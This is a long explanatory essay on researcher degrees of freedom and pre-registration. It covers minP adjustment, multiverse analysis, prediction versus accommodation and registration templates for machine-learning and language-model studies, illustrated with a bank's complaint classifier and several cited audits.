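A report can sound rigorous even if its models were chosen after their results were known. Vaccaro gives the example "Across three models from different families and architectures, we find consistent evidence" of anchoring. Readers would normally take this agreement as a robustness check. Suppose four of nine models show the effect. If a researcher picks three at random before running anything, all three will show it only about 5% of the time (4 of the 84 possible trios). After running all nine, the researcher could pick such a trio every time, and the published sentence would be the same. Vaccaro calls the result of this later selection an illusion of robustness, and considers three models named in advance and all reported to be much stronger evidence than the three that "worked" out of six.

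### Correcting the best p-value

Some researchers want a single answer at the end, and a specification curve may not give them one. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, let them report their most favourable analysis, provided they correct its p-value for all the others they tried. The method works as follows:

1. Run all the analyses and note the smallest p-value.
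2. Shuffle the outcomes at random among the cases, so that any remaining association is chance.
3. Run all the analyses again on the shuffled data and note the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at least as small as the real one.

Mandl and colleagues give the example of a 2008 study which claimed that women who ate more breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to have boys (p = 0.0034). The study had also tested many other foods. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes at random, at least one of the tests gave a p-value that small about 28% of the time.

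Mandl and colleagues tried the minP adjustment on data from 3,163 operations, used to study whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect later complications. They ran 48 analyses, combining two ways to handle missing values, two models for estimating oxygen levels, two ways to tune them, two ways to average the readings and three ways to test the effect. They also simulated data sets by replacing the real complications with random ones. Without any correction, at least one of the 48 analyses was significant in 70% to 76% of the simulated data sets, depending on their size. With minP, the rate stayed at the intended 5%.

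With 48 independent tests, the rate without correction would have been 91%. The analyses overlap, so the actual rate was lower, about what 23 to 28 independent tests would produce. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by 48 regardless of overlap, so it misses more real effects. MinP accounts for the overlap automatically because it runs every analysis on the same shuffled data.

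The bank could use minP to compare classifiers A and B. For each complaint, a program would swap the two classifiers' outputs with 50% probability. It would then recalculate every metric on every slice. But shuffling can test a stricter claim than the researcher intends. Mandl and colleagues note that shuffling people between two groups makes the groups' spreads equal as well as their averages. Swapping outputs similarly assumes that A and B are interchangeable, but A flags far more complaints, so a small p-value for recall might show only that A has a looser threshold. In studies that control for other variables, simple shuffling also breaks links that the researcher needs to keep. Finally, minP corrects for selection over noise but does not correct for selection over estimands.

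### Who chooses the list

All these methods start from a list of defensible analyses that somebody has to write. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, question the assumption that the options on such a list are equally good. Sometimes a researcher has no reason to prefer one option, but in other cases one is better justified than another. For example, whether to count legal threats as urgent may be a matter of taste, but phone calls should not be dropped if the bank will use the classifier on them.

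A list of analyses can mislead in either direction. The bank's team could pad its table with "emails over ten words", "emails in English" and "emails without attachments", and the middle of the curve would rise towards the figures for emails. A critic could make a sound result look weak by adding poor analyses. Nettle, in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, says that nothing is gained by showing null results from hundreds of specifications that no reasonable person would propose, and that every specification must test the same research question.

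Mandl and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which 99 unsuitable analyses find nothing and one good analysis detects a real effect. A test based on the median result, which Simonsohn and colleagues suggested as one way to judge a whole curve, would almost certainly miss the effect. MinP would probably detect it, because it uses only the smallest p-value. But the 99 bad analyses still make the effect harder to detect. If all 100 were independent, the good one would need a p-value below about 0.0005 to stay significant after the correction. At p = 0.001, which is strong evidence for a single planned test, the adjusted value would be about 0.095.

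It therefore helps to keep the list short. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that a small set of theory-based analyses is often more informative than a huge multiverse, although researchers still disagree about how useful the approach is.

Researchers can also fix the list before they see any results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* points out that a single pre-registered analysis is still only one of many possible analyses. Vaccaro proposes registering the whole multiverse instead, including the models, prompts and settings to be tried and the rule for combining the results. The rule should be set in advance because an average, a median and a worst case can support three different conclusions from the same curve.

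A team that fixes its list of analyses in advance can no longer add or drop any according to how they turned out. The list may still be a poor one, and a team that knows its classifier well can guess which options will make it look good. The bank's team could commit to all four versions of recall and name the first, for all complaints with legal threats included, as its main result. A reader who thinks that legal threats were never urgent could still look up the 83%.

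## Why it should matter when a rule was written

Two teams, one in March and one in June, test the bank's classifier on the same 2,000 complaints. Both decide that legal threats are not urgent, and both report a recall of 83% (150 of 180 urgent complaints). The March team wrote that rule before running the classifier, while the June team wrote it after counting legal threats as urgent and getting a recall of 75%.

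Most people would trust the March team more, even though the data, rule, arithmetic and classifier are the same in both cases. It is hard to say why, because nothing in the calculation depends on the date.

Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, describes a version of the puzzle that Musgrave posed in 1974. One scientist builds a theory to fit two sets of data, P and Q. Another builds the same theory from P alone and then finds that it also fits Q. Q seems to support the theory only in the second case, even though the theory is the same. People do care about the difference. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, quote Gardner's view that lying about having predicted a result is akin to fabricating one, whereas such a lie would be harmless if timing had no bearing on the evidence.

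### Peirce's poets

The philosopher C. S. Peirce argued in *A Theory of Probable Inference* (1883) that researchers must decide which characteristic they are looking for before they examine a sample, which he called predesignation. Anyone who looks first can find some obscure characteristic that all the items share. He illustrated this with the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who had died at 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. Peirce found two more patterns of this kind, and saw no reason to expect any of them in the next poet's age.

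The chemist Lyon Playfair had made the same mistake in earnest. He noticed that the specific gravities of diamond, graphite and charcoal were close to the square, cube and fourth roots of carbon's atomic weight, and proposed a similar law for other elements. He had to adjust the formula to fit silicon and boron. Peirce refused to count any case that had needed an adjustment. The law held for four of the eight specific gravities that remained. Peirce then paired specific gravities with the atomic weights of other elements, and concluded that the law did no better than chance.

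One of the silicon figures was uncertain. Without accusing Playfair of unfairness, Peirce remarked that Playfair might have found reasons to prefer another value if it had suited the law better. Gelman and Loken made much the same point about forking paths 130 years later.

Peirce also allowed exceptions. Checking 1,000 characteristics named in advance requires a margin of error only about five times as wide as checking one, and 25 times as many observations make up for the difference. Few people could think of 1,000 striking characteristics. So a striking pattern in a large sample, unlike one in the digits of poets' ages, deserves some trust even if nobody named it beforehand.

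### Prediction and accommodation

Other philosophers thought the date irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces a long dispute over whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it (accommodation). John Stuart Mill wrote that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called their special value "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason makes it more credible, so a lucky guess is no more credible for having come first. On this view, if the March team had a good reason to leave out legal threats, the June team can give the same reason.

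A more modest view, weak predictivism, survives this objection. It holds that prediction matters only as a sign of something else. In an example by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the 100th. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also with heads for the 100th, and gets the first 99 right. The second person almost certainly has a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is one in 2^99. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people's predictions for the next flip then look about equally good, because anyone can see the pattern.

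Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that prediction is a sign that a theorist has not overfitted. To measure the risk of overfitting, they use the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, so an extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises the log-probability by more than one. Exceptions in a rubric can act like these parameters. A team could add one for legal threats, another for cards that failed for an hour, and so on, until the rubric fits the classifier's particular mistakes.

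Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If they propose the same theory, or if observers can calculate and compare the two theories' scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If observers do not know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

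This partly resolves the puzzle. A reader who has both teams' reports should trust the two figures equally, because the March team arrived at the rule without seeing the results and the June team's figure matches theirs. The date the rule was written matters to a reader who has only one report.

### Tests that a claim could have failed

Pre-registration is the practice of publishing a time-stamped plan before seeing the data. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on the blog Error Statistics, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo explains the value of this timing in terms of severe testing. A claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false.

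Suppose each team wants to show that the classifier catches at least 80% of urgent complaints. The bank can report 75%, 83%, 84% or 96%, depending on whether it counts phone calls and legal threats. The March team committed to one of these figures without knowing what it would be. The June team knew that 75% had fallen short and could still pass with any of the other three, so it ran little risk of missing the target.

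The data that suggest a claim can sometimes also test it well. Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average SAT score. The claim that the average is *x* comes from the scores, but it could hardly fit them if it were false. She also once worked out what kind of car had dented hers by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent. She contrasts these cases with a study that looked for correlations between many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

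The June team's 83% is like the SAT average if the team uses it only to describe these complaints under the stated rule, but more like the infant study if the team uses it as proof that the classifier is good enough.

### If only the observed data count

Some statisticians deny that what might have happened affects the evidence. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence that data provide about a set of hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data actually observed, so analyses that nobody ran are irrelevant.

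Suppose two people each check 12 of the classifier's verdicts and find nine right and three wrong. One had planned to check 12, and the other had planned to stop at the third error. If the classifier were right only half the time, the chance of a result at least this good would be 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second. Only the second result is significant at the usual 5% level. But under both plans, the probability of the observed results is proportional to *p*⁹(1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the classifier's true accuracy. Someone who follows the likelihood principle therefore draws the same conclusion from both. Mayo quotes Rosenkrantz, who wrote that the principle implies "the irrelevance of predesignation".

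Mayo replies on Error Statistics that a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks good will reach false conclusions more often in the long run, even if this measure of evidence does not change. She also argues that such a researcher has done a poor job of separating a real effect from a spurious one in the case at hand.

The likelihood principle describes how to reason from the data one has, but the June team's readers have only a rule and a figure, so the principle helps the team less than it first appears to. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers makes a similar point in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"* (2019), on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. He argues that a perfect Bayesian, someone who updates probabilities without bias, would not need pre-registration if the data were complete, but that real people receive data that others have selected.

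Reporting the best result from several rules can weaken the evidence that a high score provides. Suppose that, under any one rule, a good classifier scores above 80% with probability 0.9 and a poor one with probability 0.2, and that a reader initially considers the classifier equally likely to be good or poor. If a rule fixed in advance gives a score above 80%, the probability that the classifier is good rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If instead the team tried five rules with independent results and reported the best, a good classifier would almost certainly pass, but a poor one would also pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so the probability would rise only to 60%. A reader can accept the likelihood principle and still want to know when the rule was written, because the date helps to show which calculation applies.

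### The argument from selection

The case for caring about timing can now be set out in steps:

1. Several rules are defensible, and they give different figures.
2. The team would prefer some of those figures to others.
3. People who have seen the figures may let them influence the choice of rule, often without noticing. People who know nothing about the figures cannot.
4. This influence makes a favourable figure more likely even if the classifier is poor.
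5. The reader sees only the chosen rule and its figure, and has no other way to tell how the team chose.
6. A favourable figure is therefore better evidence of a good classifier if the reader knows that the team chose the rule before seeing any figures.

Keynes could accept all of this, because the conclusion is about what a reader can infer. The June team may still have had excellent reasons for its rule.

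Committing to a rule early can also tempt a team to manipulate its data. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated if the theorist built the theory to fit them than if the theorist predicted them. The March team, which can no longer change its rule, might be tempted to change the labels of a few complaints. The rule's date is most reassuring if the team could not change the labels either.

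### Three harder cases

Suppose the June team discovers after the test that 30 of the files are blank because of an export fault, and excludes them. No other rule makes sense, so the team had no alternatives to select from, and it hardly matters when the rule was written. The same conclusion follows from John Worrall's account of prediction, which considers whether a theorist needed the data to build a theory. Ptolemy's followers had to add an extra circle to Mars's orbit and adjust it to fit observations of the planet moving backwards, whereas in Copernicus's system Mars must appear to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it. The team likewise did not need to see the scores to decide that blank files should be excluded.

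Once people have seen what a rule does, it often looks to them like the only natural choice. Leaving out legal threats seems natural to someone thinking of the legal department, but someone thinking of the customer would find it perverse. Choi doubts that outsiders can easily tell whether a theory in a less developed field came from reasoning or from the data, and sees this as an argument for pre-registration.

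Suppose the March team spent the winter trying dozens of rubrics. If it tried them on the test set, its rule is post hoc despite the early date. If it tried them on older complaints, testing on new ones removes the bias from choosing a rubric that scored well by chance, but not the bias from choosing to measure something that gives a higher score. For example, a team that got 96% by counting only emails and ignoring legal threats could register that rule and expect close to 96% again.

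In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz calls this behaviour "pre-hacking". Maziarz argues that even a fully detailed plan cannot prevent it, because small changes in design can change the results and researchers have an incentive to register whichever design will give them something new to publish. Readers therefore need to know both when the team wrote the plan and what it had tried before then.

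Finally, suppose the June team asks one of the bank's lawyers to write the rule without showing the lawyer any outputs or scores. The lawyer writes the rule after the results exist, but the results do not influence it. Physicists treated general relativity similarly. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein developed the theory, but scientists took the oddity as strong confirmation because he had not used it to build the theory. Wagenmakers agrees that the order does not matter if the data did not shape the theory, and mentions that astrophysicists commonly use blinded analysis, in which analysts choose their methods without seeing the real results.

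The lawyer's rule deserves about as much trust as the March team's if the lawyer knew nothing. The lawyer's ignorance is harder to check than a date, since someone might have mentioned the 75%. The team might also have asked three lawyers and used the answer that helped it most.

### A registered rule can still be a bad one

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that pre-registration does little for a weak theory. In their view, a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory behind it. In an earlier draft, they pointed out that a lucky guess is not a useful theory, and that registering the guess would not improve it. They also argued that a strong theory dictates which comparisons to make, so the problem of testing many at once does not arise.

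The same criticism applies to rubrics. The bank could register a rule that every complaint over 500 words is urgent. Nobody could then suspect the team of choosing the rule to suit its results, but readers would learn almost nothing about urgency from the recall figure.

In *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi add that researchers can use existing data to test a post hoc explanation if the explanation has implications beyond what they introduced it to explain. If the June team says that legal threats can wait because the legal department already answers them within a day, the bank can check that claim against its records. Donkin and Szollosi conclude that a good argument should not count for less because someone thought of it later.

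Wagenmakers agrees that pre-registration cannot make up for weak theory, but says its main purpose is to protect researchers from their own biases. He compares it to counterbalancing (varying the order of conditions across participants), which nobody rejects just because bad experiments can use it too. Donkin and Szollosi answer that a lack of counterbalancing can make a study bad, whereas a lack of pre-registration never does so by itself.

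BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, asks how strong a theory must be to settle how researchers construct an outcome measure or handle outliers and missing data. A theory could be strong enough to be useful and still leave room for selective reporting. This reply is especially persuasive for classifiers, because no theory of customer complaints determines how long a card must stop working before its owner has "lost access to money".

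Szollosi and colleagues are right that writing a bad rule early does not make it good, but the argument from selection does not assume that it does. Peikert and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *The Objective of Preregistration* that such criticism applies to one justification for pre-registration, the separation of confirmatory from exploratory research, and not to the practice itself.

### How much credit the date earns

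How much an early date matters depends on what else readers can check. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretability and Credibility of Research Findings?*, questions whether knowing a study's history adds anything when the study is already transparent, for example by giving clear reasons for its hypotheses and analyses. Readers cannot tell from good reasons alone what results the other rules would have given. But if the bank published the classifier's output and the relevant details for every complaint, readers could calculate recall under any rule they chose, and the date would hardly matter. Since customers' complaints are private, the bank could at least publish all four figures.

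Readers who have only the 83% can treat it as an ordinary estimate if the rule is dated March. The figure is based on 180 complaints, so chance alone makes it uncertain by about five points either way. If the rule is dated June, readers also have to allow for other rules the team might have rejected because of the results they gave, and they cannot know that one of those rules gave 75%. Neither date helps the bank decide whether a customer who threatens to sue needs a same-day answer.

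## Pre-registration, what it fixes and what it leaves open

The time stamp on a pre-registration proves only that the document existed on a certain day. If the bank's team had registered the sentence "we will measure how well the classifier finds urgent complaints", it could have reported any of its four recall figures, from 75% to 96%, and still followed its plan. A useful registration has to be more specific, and readers also need to know what the researchers had tried before writing it.

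Medicine and psychology have years of practice with pre-registration. According to Vaccaro, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now lists over half a million studies, and the Open Science Framework (OSF), a registry that many psychologists use, holds more than 100,000 registrations. These registries' forms fit machine learning badly because a team cannot describe its finished classifier before training it, whereas a psychologist can plan a whole analysis before the first participant arrives.

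### Registering the problem, then the model

Hofman and colleagues therefore split the registration in two. Researchers describe the problem before they train anything, and describe the finished model before they test it. The table paraphrases most of the questions on their forms and adds answers that the bank's team might give.

| When | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | What is the outcome, and how will you measure it? | "Urgent" under the current rubric, legal threats included |
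| | What will the model use to predict it? | The text of the complaint and how it arrived |
| | How will you build the training and test data? | A random split by customer |
| | Will you filter or transform the data? | Only to remove blank files |
| | Which metrics will you use, and with what threshold? | Recall on all urgent complaints, at the threshold chosen on the validation set |
| | Which baselines will you compare it with? | The bank's current classifier, tuned with equal effort |
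| Before testing | Which method did you use, and how did you train it? | The exact settings and random seed |
| | Have you accessed the test data in any way? | No |
| | Do you plan any secondary analyses? | Recall for emails and for phone calls |
| | Has anything changed since the first form? | The model no longer uses how the complaint arrived |

The first form requires researchers to name the outcome beforehand. This is meant to prevent searches like the one for a version of depression that was easy to predict, which locking away the test set does not prevent. Researchers may still look at the data before they fill in the form, for example to find missing or miscoded answers, but Hofman and colleagues do not allow them to examine relations between the inputs and the outcome, such as correlations.

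The team doesn't have to state in the first form what kind of model it will use, because it can compare fifty models on the validation set without biasing the test score, provided it settles on one before testing. In the second form, the team records its choice and can revise its earlier answers, since training often reveals a fault in the plan. Readers can then see any change and judge its effect.

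Hofman and colleagues expect the forms to help most where researchers cannot easily get new data. The bank receives complaints every day, so it would eventually notice if its classifier had overfitted the test set, but new complaints would not reveal that the team had picked a favourable slice.

### Six students and a depression survey

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning use the forms, each in a 90-minute session. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 school survey, with 12 possible measures of depression and 24 possible predictors. Before the session they received the training data with the outcome columns shuffled. They could see how many answers were missing and how the rest were distributed, but not any real link between behaviour and depression. The bank's team could likewise shuffle the labels before exploring its complaints.

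Most of the students found the first form easy, but several wrote down ideas where they were meant to commit to a plan. One considered registering both a classification and a regression. Another considered filling gaps in the data with either the mean or the most common value, and a third named a technique for selecting inputs without saying how to apply it. All six named standard metrics such as precision, recall and F1, but some forgot to say whether they would report them for each class or as an average. In the earlier comparison of two classifiers, that omission would have left a researcher free to report classifier B's F1 as 0.67, 0.82 or 0.945. Even the form's sample answer, about predicting who survived the *Titanic*, lists one metric "OR" another, though perhaps only to illustrate the options.

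The forms did change some students' behavior. One student registered the mean as the value for missing answers, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the mean anyway. The researchers also had to remind several students to commit before training. They think several would otherwise have tried both classification and regression and chosen between them based on the training results.

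At the end, the researchers asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three would have followed the plan. The other three described going back to the test data: one would shrink the model, one would vary its settings and then try different combinations of inputs, and one would use test accuracy to see whether changes had helped. Two of these three also believed they could keep updating the registration.

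These students had just spent over an hour with a procedure meant to prevent that. A sample of six volunteers from one department is not enough to estimate how common the misunderstanding is, and Hofman and colleagues suspect that some researchers need more training than a short session allows. Five of the six saw benefits in pre-registration, so people can evidently approve of it without having understood it.

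### The extra questions for language models

Vaccaro's template is for experiments that treat AI agents as participants, but the bank would need most of it if a language model did the classifying or judging. Researchers using it report the exact version of the model, because a company can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. They also report the date of access, the randomness settings and the limits on answer length.

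Researchers also register every prompt word for word. A summary such as "we asked the model to act as a safety expert" would leave much of the result undetermined, since one model's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. If a language model scores the answers, researchers register its version, its prompt, and a procedure for handling disagreements and refusals to score. They must also specify in the plan how to handle the tested model's refusals and incorrectly formatted answers.

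Another field records the pilot history: how many prompts the researchers explored, which models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro points out that trying fifteen versions of a prompt isn't necessarily wrong. But the last version may have been kept because it produced the expected pattern, and readers should know that.

The template allows plans with branches. For example, researchers can register that they will give the model 500 more tokens of context if it gets less than 20% right in the pilot, and switch to harder questions if it gets more than 90% right. They may not invent such a rule after the pilot. If they want to show that a result holds across several models or prompts, they list all of them in advance and report every one. Finally, they confirm that they have not started collecting data.

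### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

When researchers pre-register a study that labels texts with a language model, readers have to trust that the study had not already been run. In a psychology experiment, the participants have not yet answered when the researcher registers the plan. But anyone can use a language model once it is released, and the texts it will label usually exist already. A researcher could therefore run the whole study, register the version that worked, and then present the results as if they had been collected after registration.

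Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, close this loophole by making the confirmatory run depend on a model that nobody outside its developer can use yet:

1. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis using current models.
2. The researcher registers all of this, with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
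3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release. It might list the model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score, and a maximum share of unusable answers. With a looser rule, the researcher could find a reason to skip a model that gave an unwelcome result.

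Thomas and colleagues tested the design on questions where any positive finding would be false. In one task, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Chatbots were not yet publicly available, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models estimated which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of consecutive days from people's food diaries. No diet or treatment had begun between the two days, and the second day was lower about half the time. A dishonest researcher would want to find many AI reviews in the first task and lower calories on the second day in the other.

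Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations, which differed in the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the answers and whether the model saw one item or ten at a time. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They tested all 11 configurations on 14 existing models from four companies, registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and then tested six later models. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration worked on the next model released.

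| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks, all models | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks on the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, failed on the first model after it | 1 | 5 |

The threshold for the food diaries, 53 out of 100, is low. A model choosing between the two days at random would reach it about 31% of the time, and a conventional 5% test would require 59. Only two of the rates that Thomas and colleagues report for this task are that high. Many of the 44 hacks were therefore probably due to chance, so there is no reason to expect them to replicate.

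In the published results, 140 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration for the food diaries (76%) missed the bar. Configurations that had just worked on one model missed it on the next 73% of the time, so having worked before was hardly any advantage, which is what the design should achieve. But the experiment provides less evidence about a prompt that pushes every model in the same direction. The prompt that included worked examples reached the bar on four consecutive models between December 2025 and February 2026, and on eight of the 17 models that gave usable answers to it, so a researcher who registered that prompt would have had a fair chance of a false finding.

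A more cunning researcher could register the configuration that had worked best on the latest model or most often in the past. At least 60% of hacks still failed under either strategy. If the plan allowed models from only one company, at least half failed, though some of these counts were very small.

To check whether the safeguard also suppressed real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. They detected these effects about as often when they switched to the next model as when they measured again with the same one. The delay would also have been short, since someone who registered on a random day in the period they studied would have waited 14.5 days on average for an eligible model.

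Waiting for a new model without pre-registering would not give the same protection. Four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that reached the threshold, and a researcher who was free to search would have found one.

Pre-registering a test on a future model only ensures that the outputs are unknown when the researcher writes the plan. The researcher still chooses the texts, the question and the definition of a positive result, and can use current models to learn which choices tend to give a favourable result.

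### Vague plans

A plan is specific enough if two strangers who followed it on the same data would report the same number. Many psychology registrations are not that specific. In *Ensuring the Quality and Specificity of Preregistrations* (2020), Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues compared 53 registrations on a detailed OSF form with 53 on a form that gave little guidance. The detailed form closed off more researcher degrees of freedom, but neither form closed off all of them. Readers agreed on how many hypotheses a plan contained only 14% of the time. Registrations on the detailed form were also independently checked for completeness, so the form's questions may not explain the whole difference.

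Singh (2026) gives an example of a specific plan in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. Compression reduces the resources needed to run a language model, usually by storing its numbers less precisely. Singh compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark, varying only the random sample of text that each method uses to calibrate itself. Under the plan, the hypothesis was supported if the better method changed with the sample in at least three of the eight cases. The plan also included a second criterion for support and one for rejection, and any other result was inconclusive. If only four cases finished, Singh would draw no conclusion. All eight finished, and the better method changed in five, so readers can confirm from the plan's threshold alone that the hypothesis was supported.

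### Undisclosed piloting and spare registrations

Researchers may have chosen even a perfectly specific plan after trying others that they did not report. The pilot history in Vaccaro's template addresses this only if researchers fill it in honestly. Singh's paper, for example, names five claims that Singh had collected for the audit and two pairs of models that Singh had compared before writing the plan. Singh kept the five claims in the study, having seen only their wording and calculated nothing from them, but left all 99 results from the two pairs out of every headline figure.

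Researchers can also register several plans and publish only the one that worked. If five privately registered configurations each had an independent 27% chance of working on the next model, at least one would work 79% of the time. Registries make this harder. According to Thomas and colleagues, the registration site AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the OSF makes every registration public after a set period.

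These measures conflict with researchers' wish to protect their ideas. When a student in Hofman and colleagues' trial worried that a public plan would let others copy ideas, Hofman and colleagues replied that registries let researchers keep a plan private until they are ready to release it. But if a plan can stay private indefinitely, researchers can also choose never to release it when the result is disappointing. A fixed release date protects the idea until then and still exposes failures.

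### Departures from the plan

Researchers often depart from their registered plans. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 registered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Two followed the plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. Most departures involved sample sizes, exclusions or statistical analyses.

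Researchers also change their hypotheses after registering them. In *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues found that about half of the registered studies they examined left out at least one registered hypothesis, and more than half added an unregistered one. They did not find good evidence that the added hypotheses were more likely to be significant, so carelessness may explain many of the changes.

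When plans are this loose and followed this loosely, registration may not change results much. In 2024, van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro cites this comparison as evidence that registered studies do report smaller effects, which is the opposite of what it found. The comparison covers pre-registration as psychologists practised it, and a detailed plan that researchers actually follow could do better.

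Software can at least prevent researchers from quietly rewriting a plan. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who compared 12 judge prompts) describes one way to do this. A program calculates a hash from the file containing the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and scoring scripts. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. The program recalculates it whenever someone saves a change to the project, and rejects the change if the hashes differ. If Zhang finds a real flaw in the criteria, Zhang puts the correction in a new version with its own hash and flags the change in any results published under that version.

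Locking a plan prevents changes to its text, but a researcher can still depart from it. Singh did so by accident. Part of the audit compared compressed models with their originals, using published records of each model's answers. If the records from the newest test run did not match, the plan required trying earlier runs. The program checked only the newest run, so the audit got no data from 11 pairs of models. These were the pairs whose compressed model someone had tested again later, which was more likely for popular models, so the omissions were not random.

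Singh found the mistake by writing a new program from the text of the plan and checking ten results. All 262 figures compared were right, but the set of results was wrong. Correcting this and a second fault raised the number of usable results from 1,254 to 1,807. In the older of the two collections, the share of comparisons with a detectable difference rose from 17.5% to 26.5%. The audit's main verdicts did not change. Singh says the correction was made after seeing results, but the plan had already determined what it should be.

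### One sentence and four headlines

The same audit shows how much can depend on reading a plan correctly. Singh examined published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and asked whether the tests behind them were large enough to support that. The answer depends on the margin, the largest difference that one is prepared to call negligible. If *d* is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and *m* is the margin, the number of questions needed is approximately

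*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*d* / *m*)²

The two constants come from the normal curve. They give a 5% chance of wrongly declaring two models equivalent when they differ by the full margin, and an 80% chance of correctly declaring them equivalent when they do not differ. With *d* at 12%, a margin of two percentage points requires about 1,855 questions, and a margin of 0.15 points requires about 330,000.

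The plan set the margin at two points for every claim, and added that Singh would also use "the claim's own margin when it states one". None of the claims stated a margin, and Singh at first applied two points throughout. But after rereading the plan, Singh treated the largest score difference reported in each source as that source's margin.

| Reading of the plan | Claims whose tests were too small |
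|---|---|
| Two points for every claim | 1 of 12 |
| The largest difference that each source reported | 5 |
| The same, without one claim that used an unsuitable metric | 4 |
| Two points for every claim, after corrections | 1 of 11 |

The figure of four was public for ten days before Singh withdrew it on 31 July 2026. A reported difference is a result, whereas a margin is a tolerance set before seeing results. Confusing the two had held the claims to a much harsher standard than the plan authorised and made the audit's headline more dramatic. Only the claim found in the first reading remains.

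Singh froze and dated the file before calculating any of these figures, so the time stamp could not have revealed the problem. Readers can follow it because Singh kept the original wording, added a dated amendment and reported the numbers in the order they appeared. Working through one invented claim with no stated margin before freezing the plan would probably have exposed the ambiguity. This was one of seven passages in the plan that needed a ruling. On another point, an existing function in Singh's own software would have silently raised every required sample size by about 27%.

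### Rules that turn out badly

A rule can also be clear and registered in advance but still be wrong. No source in Singh's audit reported *d*, so the registered plan was to estimate it from the most similar compressed models on record. Two of the claims concerned pruning, which removes parts of a model and has no setting for numerical precision, so their precision field was blank. A labelling gap had also left that field blank for 183 results from models that stored their numbers less precisely, and the rule matched the two claims with those results. Singh kept the match because changing a registered rule after seeing the results would have been worse, but warned readers about it. Neither claim's verdict depended on the match.

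Rules for matching answers are especially prone to such surprises. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) built a system that helps a language model decide whether to rely on a document or its own memory. They score a short answer as correct if it is the same as the reference answer, if it contains the reference and is at most three words longer, or if the reference contains it. This rule sensibly accepts "the city of Paris" for "Paris", but as worded it would also accept "not Paris", and it would accept "York" for "New York City".

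The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer accepted as correct counts twice. If the rule wrongly accepted 2% of a system's answers, that system's score would rise by four points. The error largely cancels when two systems give such answers equally often, but a system that gives short, incomplete names more often would gain an advantage. Someone who discovers the error after the test should publish the registered score alongside scores for every system under the corrected rule. Correcting only the answers that look suspicious would repeat the mistake of reviewing only a model's errors.

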